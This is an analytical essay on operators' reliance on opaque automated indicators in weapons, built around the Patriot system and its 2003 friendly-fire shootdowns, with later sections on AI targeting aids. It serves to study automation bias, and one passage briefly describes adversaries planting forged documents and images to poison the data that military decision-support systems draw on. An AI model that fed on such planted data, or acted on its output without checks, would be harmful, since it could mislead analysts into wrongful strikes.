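# Opaque automation in weapons and operators' reliance on what their displays tell them

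## What a weapon operator sees and what the operator can check

People who fire modern weapons rarely see their targets. Sensors send data to a computer, which displays a symbol, label or number on a screen, and a person acts on it, sometimes within a minute. An *indicator* is anything a system displays to its operator as information about the world or about itself, such as a symbol, alarm, score, status light or recommendation. *Opacity* means that the person relying on an output cannot find out how the system produced it.

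Three kinds of system recur in the evidence. Air-defence systems detect aircraft and missiles and fire interceptors at them. Nuclear warning systems are the satellites, radars and computers a state uses to watch for a missile attack on itself. AI decision-support systems for targeting sort surveillance data and propose people or places to strike, while a human makes the formal decision.

Air defence is the easiest place to begin because an outsider can follow the whole path from sensor to trigger in one manual, the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), which the Army cleared for public release in 1994. It covers the Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that entered service in 1984. Engineers have upgraded the Patriot several times since the manual was published, so it is a guide to the system's structure but not to its current settings.

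### From an echo to a launch

The crew of a Patriot battery operates it from one shelter on the back of a truck, connected by cable to an unmanned radar. One console operator starts and monitors engagements, while a second tries to prevent engagements of friendly aircraft.

The computer steers the radar beam across an assigned sector and above a lower limit. The crew sets that limit from a map and the look of the terrain so that the beam is not wasted on hillsides, though a crew that expects combat at any moment can skip the mapping. Lines on the console mark the edges of the search, but a blank patch within them may be empty sky or a valley that the beam passes over.

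Once the radar has a stable fix on an object, the computer keeps a *track*, a running record of its position, speed, height and identity. Operators then work from the track instead of the radar echo. The battalion's computer compares the track with those of neighbouring batteries, merges any it classifies as the same object, and sends back any identity already assigned to that object. The merged symbol has one position and one identity, however well or badly the radars agreed. If the battalion's track file fills up, the software deletes the tracks it rates least threatening, including those of distant aircraft it has identified as friends. A number on the display shows the level of this pruning, but the deleted tracks no longer appear.

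One display, the A-scope, brings the operator closer to the raw signal. It plots two traces of echo strength against distance, and the operator can use it to help the system classify an aircraft that is jamming the radar. While it is open, the map doesn't show defended sites, flight corridors or other fixed features. The U.S. Army advised operators who felt overwhelmed by prompts to use the A-scope to switch the prompts off, saying that the system performs no worse without it.

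*Classification* assigns the track to a type, such as airliner, fighter or missile. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features that Patriot's software analyses. The radar also sends the aircraft a coded radio signal, and a correct reply marks it as friendly. This exchange is called *identification friend or foe*, or IFF. The software then assigns an identity using values and weights that soldiers loaded before the battle. The 1987 list has six identities: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. A track that barely meets the criteria for "hostile" gets the same label as one that easily meets them. The Army preferred automatic identification to manual because, with good criteria, the computer would work "more rapidly, reliably, and consistently".

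The Patriot console shows an object's identity as a colour, with green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Bertuccelli, 2004). The system's recommendation is the to-be-engaged queue, a ranked list of the most threatening targets that the battery can engage. The ranking doesn't show how much more threatening one target is than the next, and the Army left the weights behind it to a separate classified manual.

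In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch by pressing a switch marked ENGAGE, mostly working down the queue from the top. Bertuccelli allowed about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for verifying and identifying the target, and another 20 seconds for choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile. These are rough classroom figures, but they indicate roughly how long a person would have to object.

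### Indicators about the world and about the machine

The indicator "hostile missile" describes the world, while "IFF working" describes the machine. The difference matters because a person would check them in different ways, and because a fault in the machine can make the information it displays about the world wrong without warning.

Indicators misled both the operators and the aircrew one night in March 2003, when a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed the two men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The criteria for that label were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) set had a fault that the crew did not know about, most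 likely a power failure of a type that did not always trigger a warning. The absence of a warning light also serves as an indicator, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment appeared to the crew to be working normally. The air force had a procedure for flying home with a dead IFF set, but a crew could follow it only if they knew the set had failed.

An indicator can be out of date as well as false. Ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started and found it in order, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. Whenever a Patriot battery narrowed its search, the battalion's staff received an alert, but the sector lines on their map did not move, which left the display out of date.

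An incomplete indicator reports accurate information but leaves some out. The pruned track file is one example. Another is the GO signal from the built-in tests described in *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual. Each stage of the countdown must pass its test, and a single malfunction keeps the rocket motor from igniting. The tests don't check the target's identity, so a missile can be GO even when the target is the wrong aircraft.

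Operators can also misread an accurate indicator. A green light for Patriot's data link meant that units were acknowledging at least 90 percent of the messages sent. An operator could misread it as a sign that the network was in good order, and the U.S. Army warned its soldiers that green did not give the total picture.

The crew enters some of the data that the system is set to accept as correct. Soldiers typed in how they had determined the radar's position and alignment. If they entered "survey" for both, the battalion's computer left that battery out of the routine that corrects position errors between radars. Entering "survey" for both by mistake would therefore have switched off a check that might have revealed the error.

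### Where opacity comes from

Wood and Rebera's *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in principle, where no user or developer can understand the system, from opacity in practice, where somebody could but the person using it cannot. They take from Jenna Burrell's work on algorithms the idea that opacity depends partly on the user. The distinction is useful for weapons, where four different things can prevent an operator from getting an explanation.

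Complicated written rules are the oldest source of opacity. Wood and Rebera set rule-based AI aside as generally transparent, which seems fair for an engineer with the code and time to read it, but much less so for a crew. The soldiers in Kuwait saw a symbol, which did not reveal that the criteria behind it described anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. By Wood and Rebera's distinction, Patriot was opaque in practice to the people who fired it, long before weapons used neural networks. Training can help with some of this. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, reports that since 2003 instructors have taught trainees how to query a classification and look for evidence against it.

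Learned models are hard to inspect for a different reason. Developers give a program large numbers of examples instead of writing rules, and the program sets its own numerical weights from those examples. Wood and Rebera point out that nobody may know afterwards which parts of the result come from human instructions and which from statistical patterns in the data. The model has too many weights for anyone to review in full, and a developer who retrains it every few weeks may replace it before a review could finish.

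How much someone can find out about a weapon depends on their security clearance. An officer with the right clearance could consult the classified manual on Patriot's weights, but a civilian researcher could not. After the events of 2003, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its Patriot study and kept the full report classified. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) concede in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of AI, that discussing some of these systems takes "educated guesswork".

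Even a person who understands the software perfectly can be unable to judge data whose origin is lost. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the U.S. Army War College, Pfaff (2026) counts provenance, the record of where data came from, among the grounds for trusting a system that describes the current state of affairs. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform made by the software company Palantir, as combining data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and even social media posts. If a fused report reaches an analyst without its sources, the analyst can't tell whether two items that agree are separate observations or the same observation counted twice. Patriot had a mild form of this problem whenever a track arrived with an identity that another unit had given it.

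Machine learning probably changes less than one might expect for a crew with a minute to decide, since nobody could inspect Patriot's rules in that minute either. It matters more beforehand, and most after an accident. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems back to the decision trees of the 1970s, which experts built by hand. A person who writes a rule can at least ask what else might satisfy it. Wood and Rebera argue that users of a learned model may not know what mistakes it can make, and so cannot restrict its use to avoid them. After the Patriot accident, the British inquiry could name the criteria at fault and judge that they should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq. A learned model may have no such criteria to correct. Its developers can retrain it, but they would then have to find the new model's errors.

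### Bias, aversion and the independent check

*Automation bias* means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, an operator might fire at a friendly aircraft because its symbol is red. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, an officer at battalion might see no tracks in a sector and assume it is clear, when in fact the battery there stopped its search early.

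The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting automated advice that is good enough to follow. Hawley describes a similar problem, which he calls under-trust. Operators who will not give the system enough latitude cannot keep up with a mass ballistic missile attack.

*Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches the system's accuracy in the current situation. A crew with calibrated trust might readily accept the label "ballistic missile" on a steep, fast track but question the label "missile" on a track descending along the route friendly aircraft use to fly home. Hawley thinks crews build this trust slowly, by learning from experience when the system works well and when it doesn't, and that complacency undermines it.

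These problems would matter less if operators could look at the scene for themselves. An *independent check* uses information that would not share the indicator's error. Wood and Rebera give the example of recognition software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the software used the same video, this check is only partly independent. The guard would not repeat errors caused by the software's training, but a blurred picture could lead both to the wrong conclusion.

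A check that looks independent can rely on evidence the system has already used. The Patriot crew in Kuwait interrogated the track by IFF and got no response. But according to the Ministry of Defence, the lack of an IFF response was already one of the characteristics by which Patriot identified hostile missiles, so the result that seemed to confirm the symbol had helped produce it. A friendly aircraft with a failed IFF set would also give no response. A second radar picture from elsewhere would have been a better check, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it had only a radio relay through its neighbour.

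A check can also come too late. Pfaff notes that operators may be unable to tell in the moment whether a machine has identified a vehicle correctly, although they can in principle verify the identification later and have the model retrained if it was wrong. This helps future users, but not the operator who must decide now or whoever is in the vehicle.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military automation usually describe the human role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle from sensing to action. With a person *in the loop*, the system waits for approval before acting. With a person *on the loop*, it proceeds unless the person intervenes. With a person *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the system is running, as with an autonomous weapon that has flown beyond the range of its radio link.

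Patriot can operate in two of these positions, depending on the selected mode. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley regards automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few opportunities for a crew to influence an engagement in progress.

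Wood and colleagues suggest asking whether software that does not itself fire advises, recommends or executes. A system that recommends targets leaves a person in the loop by definition, since someone has to act on the recommendation.

An approval button shows that the machine waited for the operator, but not that the operator could judge what they were approving. Wood and Rebera list several reasons why someone in or on the loop may be unable to intervene as required: they may understand the system poorly, be unable to see the relevant steps, have too little time to react, or already be inclined to agree. An operator who presses ENGAGE on the top entry of a queue, with only the information supplied by the queue's own software, accepts the software's judgment without adding their own.

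American air-defence systems have long been required to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined the term and that officials declare the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. The Defense Science Board found much the same tendency in the Patriot units of 2003, whose operating protocol was largely automatic and whose operators had learned in training to trust the software.

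This does not mean that every weapon should wait for a considered human decision. Even Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and the steps of an interception are too complex, for a person to take direct part in each one. People mostly exercise their judgment before such an engagement, when they choose the mode and load the criteria.

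## Why people come to rely on an indicator they cannot check

The people who load the criteria into an air-defence system determine in advance how readily it will label an aircraft a missile. The manufacturer can tell the crew what share of real missiles the system detects and what share of aircraft it wrongly flags. To judge how likely a label is to be correct, the crew also needs the *base rate*, the share of all tracks that really are missiles, which a manual can't give because it changes with the war.

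### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 percent of aircraft. Suppose one track in 1,000 is a missile and the rest are aircraft. (These figures make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real system.) Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are missiles, and the alarm flags 99 of them. The other 99,900 are aircraft, and the alarm flags 999 of those. The crew therefore gets 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9 percent, are right.

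Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(missile | alarm) = P(alarm | missile) × P(missile) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00099. The bottom adds the alarms from missiles and from aircraft, 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or 0.01098. Dividing the top by the bottom gives 0.09.

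When an alarm sounds, the crew needs to know the chance that there is a missile. The figure in "99 percent accurate" is the chance of an alarm when there is a missile, and the two are easily confused. The difference between them depends on the base rate, which is the share of tracks that are missiles. If one track in ten were a missile, as might happen during a raid, the same alarm would be right about 92 percent of the time. To stay calibrated, the crew's trust would therefore have to rise and fall with the threat, even if the machine had not changed.

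The base rate also explains why criteria as broad as those that misclassified the Tornado are so harmful. They flag more aircraft as missiles, and when few anti-radiation missiles are present, there are few correct alarms to offset the false ones.

### What a second alarm adds

Odds make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence. Before any alarm, the odds that a track is a missile are 1 to 999. The alarm is 99 times as likely to sound for a missile as for an aircraft, and statisticians call this figure the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by 99 gives 99 to 999, which is a probability of 9 percent, as before.

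A crew might also have a second alarm of the same quality, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. If both sound, the odds that the track is a missile rise by another factor of 99, to 9,801 to 999, which is a probability of about 91 percent. Among the 100,000 tracks, the second alarm sounds for 98 of the 99 missiles that set off the first, but for only about 10 of the 999 aircraft. If the second alarm stays silent, the odds return to 1 to 999, where they were before the first one sounded. However, a crew that waits for both alarms will miss about 2 percent of missiles instead of 1 percent.

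A second screen that draws on the same track gives the crew no new information. It shows a red symbol whenever the first screen does, whether the object is a missile or an aircraft, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the object is a missile stay the same.

Most real checks fall between these cases. Suppose that a tenth of the first alarm's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, such as a dead IFF set, and that the two alarms are otherwise independent. The second alarm then repeats about 109 of the 999 errors instead of 10, and a track that sets off both is a missile only about 47 percent of the time. If half the false alarms have a shared cause, the figure falls to 16 percent. Even a modest overlap makes the second alarm much less useful, because it serves mainly to rule out the first one's mistakes. Operators can't see the overlap on the screen. When two Patriot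 batteries put the same wrong label on an aircraft in 2003, their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated systems would have been.

### When to fire on an alarm that is probably false

A crew doesn't have to believe an alarm to have good reason to act on it. Call the probability that the track is a missile *p*, the cost of shooting down an aircraft by mistake *F*, and the cost of letting a missile through *M*. Firing does harm only if the track is an aircraft, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding fire does harm only if the track is a missile, so its expected cost is p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when

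p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M).

With *p* at 9 percent, the crew should fire if a missed missile would be more than about ten times as bad as a false engagement. Suppose the missile would kill 30 soldiers and the aircraft would be carrying two people. The threshold for firing is then 2 ÷ 32, or about 6 percent, so a crew that wants to minimise expected deaths should fire, even though the alarm is false ten times out of eleven. For an airliner carrying 150 people, the threshold is 150 ÷ 180, or 83 percent. One alarm leaves *p* far below that, and two independent alarms raise it just above.

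Firing on weak evidence is not in itself a sign of automation bias. A crew acting in self-defence will be killed if it wrongly holds fire. An investigator would need to know what the crew thought it stood to lose before concluding that the crew trusted the machine too much.

But the answer depends on details such as how often interceptors miss. If they stop only half of all missiles but nearly always hit an aircraft, firing at a real missile saves an average of 15 lives instead of 30. That raises the threshold to 2 ÷ 17, or about 12 percent, and the same crew with the same alarm should now hold fire.

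The formula also allows only two choices, when a crew may be able to wait for another look or switch off the radar that an anti-radiation missile is homing on. It treats every life as interchangeable, whereas the soldiers at the console are weighing their own lives against those of people who have no say in the decision. Under the law of war, the question isn't simple arithmetic either, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are.

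A rule that looks sensible for one engagement can also be intolerable as a policy. If the crew in the example fired on every alarm in 100,000 tracks, it would shoot down 999 friendly aircraft and kill 1,998 aircrew to protect at most 2,970 soldiers. This is a net gain under the formula, but no air force would keep flying under such a rule. The total harm is also greater than the sum of the individual losses, because an army that destroys its own air cover becomes easier to attack.

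The most awkward gap is *p*, because the crew needs the alarm's error rates and the base rate to calculate it, and an operator has few ways of learning either.

### Why experience does not reveal the error rate

Keeping count of how often an alarm turns out to be right is of little use to an operator who has seen only a small number of alarms. After 20 alarms, all correct, an operator still can't rule out that 14 percent of alarms are false, because a system with that error rate would produce 20 correct alarms in a row about one time in 20. Ruling out an error rate of 1 percent to the same standard would take about 300 correct alarms in a row. Real missile attacks are so rare that many operators will never see one.

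In quiet periods, when no missiles are flying, every missile alarm is false. A crew can therefore learn how often the system mistakes aircraft for missiles, but not how many real missiles it would detect. Months of false alarms may also teach the crew to disregard the alarm, so they may ignore it in a real attack.

Often nobody finds out what the target was. A crew that fires at something beyond the horizon may see only a track disappear. The truth about the Tornado came out because the dead men belonged to an allied air force, which held an inquiry. When a strike hits a building in territory that the attacker doesn't hold, other people control access to the evidence. Operators therefore learn of a biased sample of errors, because deaths on their own side are hard to overlook, while a mistaken strike on strangers can be recorded as a success. Anyone who judges a system by its known errors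 will probably think it better than it is.

Drills could fill part of the gap, but they tend to make the software look more reliable than it is in war. Scenario writers include plenty of attacks because an exercise with mostly empty sky and harmless airliners would waste the crew's time. If half the tracks in a drill are missiles, the alarm from the earlier example is right 99 percent of the time. In war, the same alarm could be right only 9 percent of the time. Drill data are also usually clean, with working IFF sets on the simulated aircraft, consistent radar positions, and no duplicate tracks. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operators had learned in training to trust the software, as one would expect from such drills.

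Keith Alexander, a former director of the U.S. National Security Agency, has urged the military to test new systems in realistic settings, such as the Army's National Training Center, before using them more widely, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026). Whether that would help with this problem depends on what the organisers count as realistic. An exercise could have convincing terrain and a skilled opponent but still leave out broken transponders and long hours in which every alarm is false.

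### Trust, attention and lost practice

Operators have to act even when they don't know an indicator's error rate, and psychologists have offered several accounts of what operators base their decisions on in that situation. The three described here come from research on automation in general, including aircraft cockpits and industrial plants, so applying them to weapons requires some inference.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See proposed that trust guides people's reliance on a system when it is too complicated for them to understand fully. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and exposed to harm. This trust can rest on the system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the task), and its purpose (what its designers built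 it to do). Opacity removes most of the evidence about process, and the rarity of attacks removes most of the evidence about performance. A crew may then have to base its trust on the system's purpose (the Army bought it to protect them), its reputation, and the opinions of colleagues and instructors.

Lee and See also distinguished the accuracy of trust from its specificity. Someone whose trust lacks specificity may trust a system about as much as it deserves on average but fail to notice which functions deserve more trust and which deserve less. This matters in Patriot, where a crew could have excellent grounds for trusting the label "ballistic missile" and carry that confidence over to "anti-radiation missile", which rests on different criteria but appears on the same screen in the same colour.

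Their account includes a feedback loop, in which trust affects how much people use a system and use affects what they learn about it. A person who switches an aid off gets no evidence about whether it has improved, so distrust can persist after the reason for it has gone. Excessive trust can be just as stable, because a person who accepts every recommendation without checking discovers only the errors that cause visible damage.

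Trust probably explains less of a weapons crew's reliance on a display than of a driver's reliance on a navigation system. Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance and noted that workload and time pressure also affect reliance. An operator with ten seconds left and no other source of information may rely completely on a label they don't trust much. Asking such a crew afterwards whether they trusted the system might reveal little about why they fired.

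In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, two problems that psychologists had mostly studied separately. Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, so that a person misses its faults. Researchers had treated automation bias mainly as a mental shortcut in decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend heavily on how people divide their attention.

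Their explanation is roughly that an operator with several things to do at once looks less often at the task that is automated and rarely goes wrong, because the others need constant work. Usually nothing bad happens, which makes it seem safe to look even less. Noticing a failure interrupts this pattern, but the less often operators look, the fewer failures they notice. The strength of the effect depends on how reliable and consistent the machine is, on the operator's attitudes and state of mind, and on the workload.

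An experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh illustrates the role of workload. Volunteers at a simulated flight console did two jobs by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. They were much worse at noticing the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When the gauges were their only task, they noticed these faults efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Because the competing jobs made such a difference, trust in the automation can't be the whole explanation for the faults the volunteers overlooked.

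Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, pointed out that someone who seldom looks at a reliable machine may be dividing their time sensibly. He argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they look less often than an ideal observer would, given how often the machine fails and how much harm the failures do. This seems right, and it involves the same kind of calculation as setting the firing threshold. His definition also means that outsiders can't tell complacency from good sense without knowing the error rate, which the operator didn't know either.

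Looking at the readings more often would not always stop people from following a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey discussed experiments in which some people called up all the readings they needed to see that a recommendation was wrong, and followed it anyway. They suggested that these people had looked at the contradictory reading without fully taking it in. If so, a log showing that an operator opened the right window doesn't prove that the operator checked the recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias among experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. However, how often people follow bad advice varies a great deal between experiments.

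Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines how automation affects operators' skill. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, chiefly taking over when the machine fails. But people keep a skill by using it. An operator who has spent years watching a machine do the work may have become a beginner again, and usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than normal.

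Taking over from an automated system requires knowing what is happening at that moment, as well as skill. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who starts paying attention only when an alarm sounds must work this out while the problem gets worse, and a Patriot crew may have less than a minute to do it.

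Her most damaging point against human supervision is that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. Designers give the computer a decision because it can weigh more variables than a person can, faster and more precisely, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator watching Patriot classify a track, for example, can notice that a label looks implausible but can't redo the classification.

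The theory of lost skill fits air defence less well than flying. A pilot who lets the autopilot do everything once knew how to fly by hand, but many Patriot operators have never done their job manually, because the system came with its automation built in. They may instead lack practice in doubting the system's labels, which they would have to get in training. Bainbridge thought simulators could help, but not with faults that nobody had thought of. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs human intervention, may require the largest investment in training.

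### Fifteen thousand items of evidence

While an air-defence crew has too little evidence to check a label, an intelligence analyst with a large database may have so much that it becomes misleading. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist who formerly directed AI at Google's cloud business, gave an example in an interview in late 2026. He had been the first adviser on AI to U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East. CENTCOM announced his appointment in *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). He also founded the startup Lovelace AI, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* (2023), so he may have a commercial interest in how armies use such tools.

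In Moore's example, a member of the armed forces becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks that a black pickup parked nearby may have some military connection. This person asks an AI system to find evidence for the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong target. This version comes from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet that credits the article to Fars, another Iranian news agency. The article opens by accusing the U.S. military of deliberate crimes, so its paraphrase of an American adviser calls for some caution, though the reasoning is sound regardless of the source.

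The article adds that this can happen without the AI system inventing anything. The system may simply do what the user asked and collect whatever agrees with a hypothesis, leaving out the rest. Under Bayes' rule, the value of the matches as evidence depends on how many the same search would return for a harmless house. If a pickup parked outside any house in the district would produce about 15,000 matches, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the search has added no evidence. The user can't see this from the results, because the system searched for only one house and only for items that agreed with the hypothesis.

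Young Journalists Club also says that many of the items may come from a single source, duplicated data, or a chain of inferences that depend on one another. Suppose the odds that the house is military are 1 to 999, and the analyst has ten weak items, each twice as likely to turn up for a military house as for a harmless one. If the items are independent, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 999, and the house is slightly more likely than not to be military. If all ten repeat one report, the odds double only once, to 2 to 999, a probability of 0.2 percent. An analyst who sees ten lines on a screen could be in either situation.

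Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, described military targeting software in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If one program flags a vehicle and another raises a building's score because the flagged vehicle is outside, the two outputs look like separate findings, but any mistake the first program made affects both.

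Reformatting can also hide a common origin. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, Thorne recounts a CNN investigation into an incident during the war with Iran in spring 2026. An American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The report added no evidence, but its readers had less reason to suspect that the claim came from a chatbot. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the error.

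An opponent can also fabricate evidence that appears to agree. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision-support systems tend to work better with more data, which encourages armies to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. An opponent can plant forged documents and synthetic images in those sources. Ten forgeries by one author may look like ten independent sources, and a search for supporting evidence would find them all.

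Alexander thinks the best safeguard against bad data is people trained to question a result. MeriTalk reports that he expects engineers to eventually stop AI from inventing facts, but that he told the audience in Washington bad source data will always be a problem. The incident with the Chinese ship partly supports his view, since a person did catch the mistake, though very late. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, draws the opposite lesson from the same incident, that having a human in the loop offers little reassurance. Both readings fit the facts, because people had several chances to stop the error and only one person is known to have done so.

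According to Young Journalists Club, Moore proposes using the time that AI saves for human judgment, and letting people examine the chain of evidence and weigh independent sources before the final decision. Nobody can trace 15,000 items by hand while a strike is pending, but software could group them by original source and run a second search for evidence that the house is harmless. The analyst would then have perhaps a few dozen sources to assess, some of which would weigh against a strike.

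## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews had to distinguish a few enemy missiles from thousands of flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles (rockets that climb, then fall to their target along an arc) heading for areas Patriot defended, and about 41,000 coalition flights. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units, and its allies deployed another 22. These units had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

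Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. American batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar. Two of the 11 American engagements, or 18 percent, were therefore against friendly aircraft, which is the rate that matters to a crew deciding whether to fire. Pilots would care more about the risk per flight, which was about one in 20,000 for coalition aircraft.

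### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London). A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database says the pilot began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence, the aircraft was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit it. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply and fired.

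This battery could use only one of the two IFF modes that mattered. Its interrogator for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The RAF Board of Inquiry thought the lack of a direct link to the battalion might have made the codes harder to get, and it counted their absence as a contributory factor. It's unclear how much the codes would have helped, because the inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF set had most likely lost its power supply, in which case it might not have answered in either mode.

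The British ground crew had tested only Mode 4. A British missile unit that regularly interrogated departing aircraft logged no fault with the Tornado, but the lack of a logged fault doesn't prove that the aircraft replied.

In the MIT master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) concluded that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. Without a data link, the crew couldn't receive identifications from radar aircraft or other units. The RAF inquiry thought that a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF set wasn't working.

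Accounts differ widely on how much time the crew had to decide. The RAF inquiry put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, put it at less than 10 seconds, but that passage is about ballistic missiles. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight. The RAF figure seems the most reliable, since the inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

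The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and engage early, and a crew that believes a missile is seconds away cannot know that the track's classification is about to change.

### Why a returning aircraft matched the criteria

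The Army has not published the numerical limits that defined an anti-radiation missile, but the general criteria largely explain the mistake. A missile homing on a radar flies towards it, loses height and doesn't answer IFF. The Tornado was doing all three. The broader the criteria, the more ordinary flights meet them. An aircraft landing near a battery can match them especially closely, because it may descend almost straight towards the radar for part of its approach.

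The Tornado's crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. The inquiry thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered the locations of the Patriot batteries and the likely paths of their missiles.

The narrower criteria that the inquiry wanted would have worked only if intelligence about Iraq's missiles was right. A missile that nobody knew Iraq had could have reached the battery without the software labelling it. The inquiry's judgment still seems sound for this war, given how many friendly aircraft there were for each enemy missile.

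### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

Shortly after the Tornado was lost, a U.S. Air Force F-16CJ destroyed a Patriot battery's radar. The system had targeted the fighter first, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. U.S. Central Command said that this incident and the Tornado's loss were "separate and distinct", but that it was considering changes to procedures.

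Published accounts differ on whether the mistake occurred in the aircraft or at the Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board wrote one sentence about the incident, stating that the aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Fox News, reporting on the same study, said that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

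Both sides may have been wrong. A fighter's warning receiver can alert the pilot that a radar is tracking the aircraft, but the alert doesn't prove that the radar is an enemy's. If such an alert misled the pilot, the pilot was in much the same position as the Patriot crew in Kuwait, with a sign of an imminent attack, little time to question it and a weapon ready to fire.

### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, was killed on 2 April when a Patriot missile hit his aircraft near Karbala as he returned from a mission. He had worried about Patriot before then. UPI (2003) quoted his description of the "airborne highways" that kept aircraft over Iraq from colliding and steered them clear of Patriot batteries.

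By then some commanders were already trying to prevent another mistake. Hawley reports that after the Tornado was lost, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any launch. The software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

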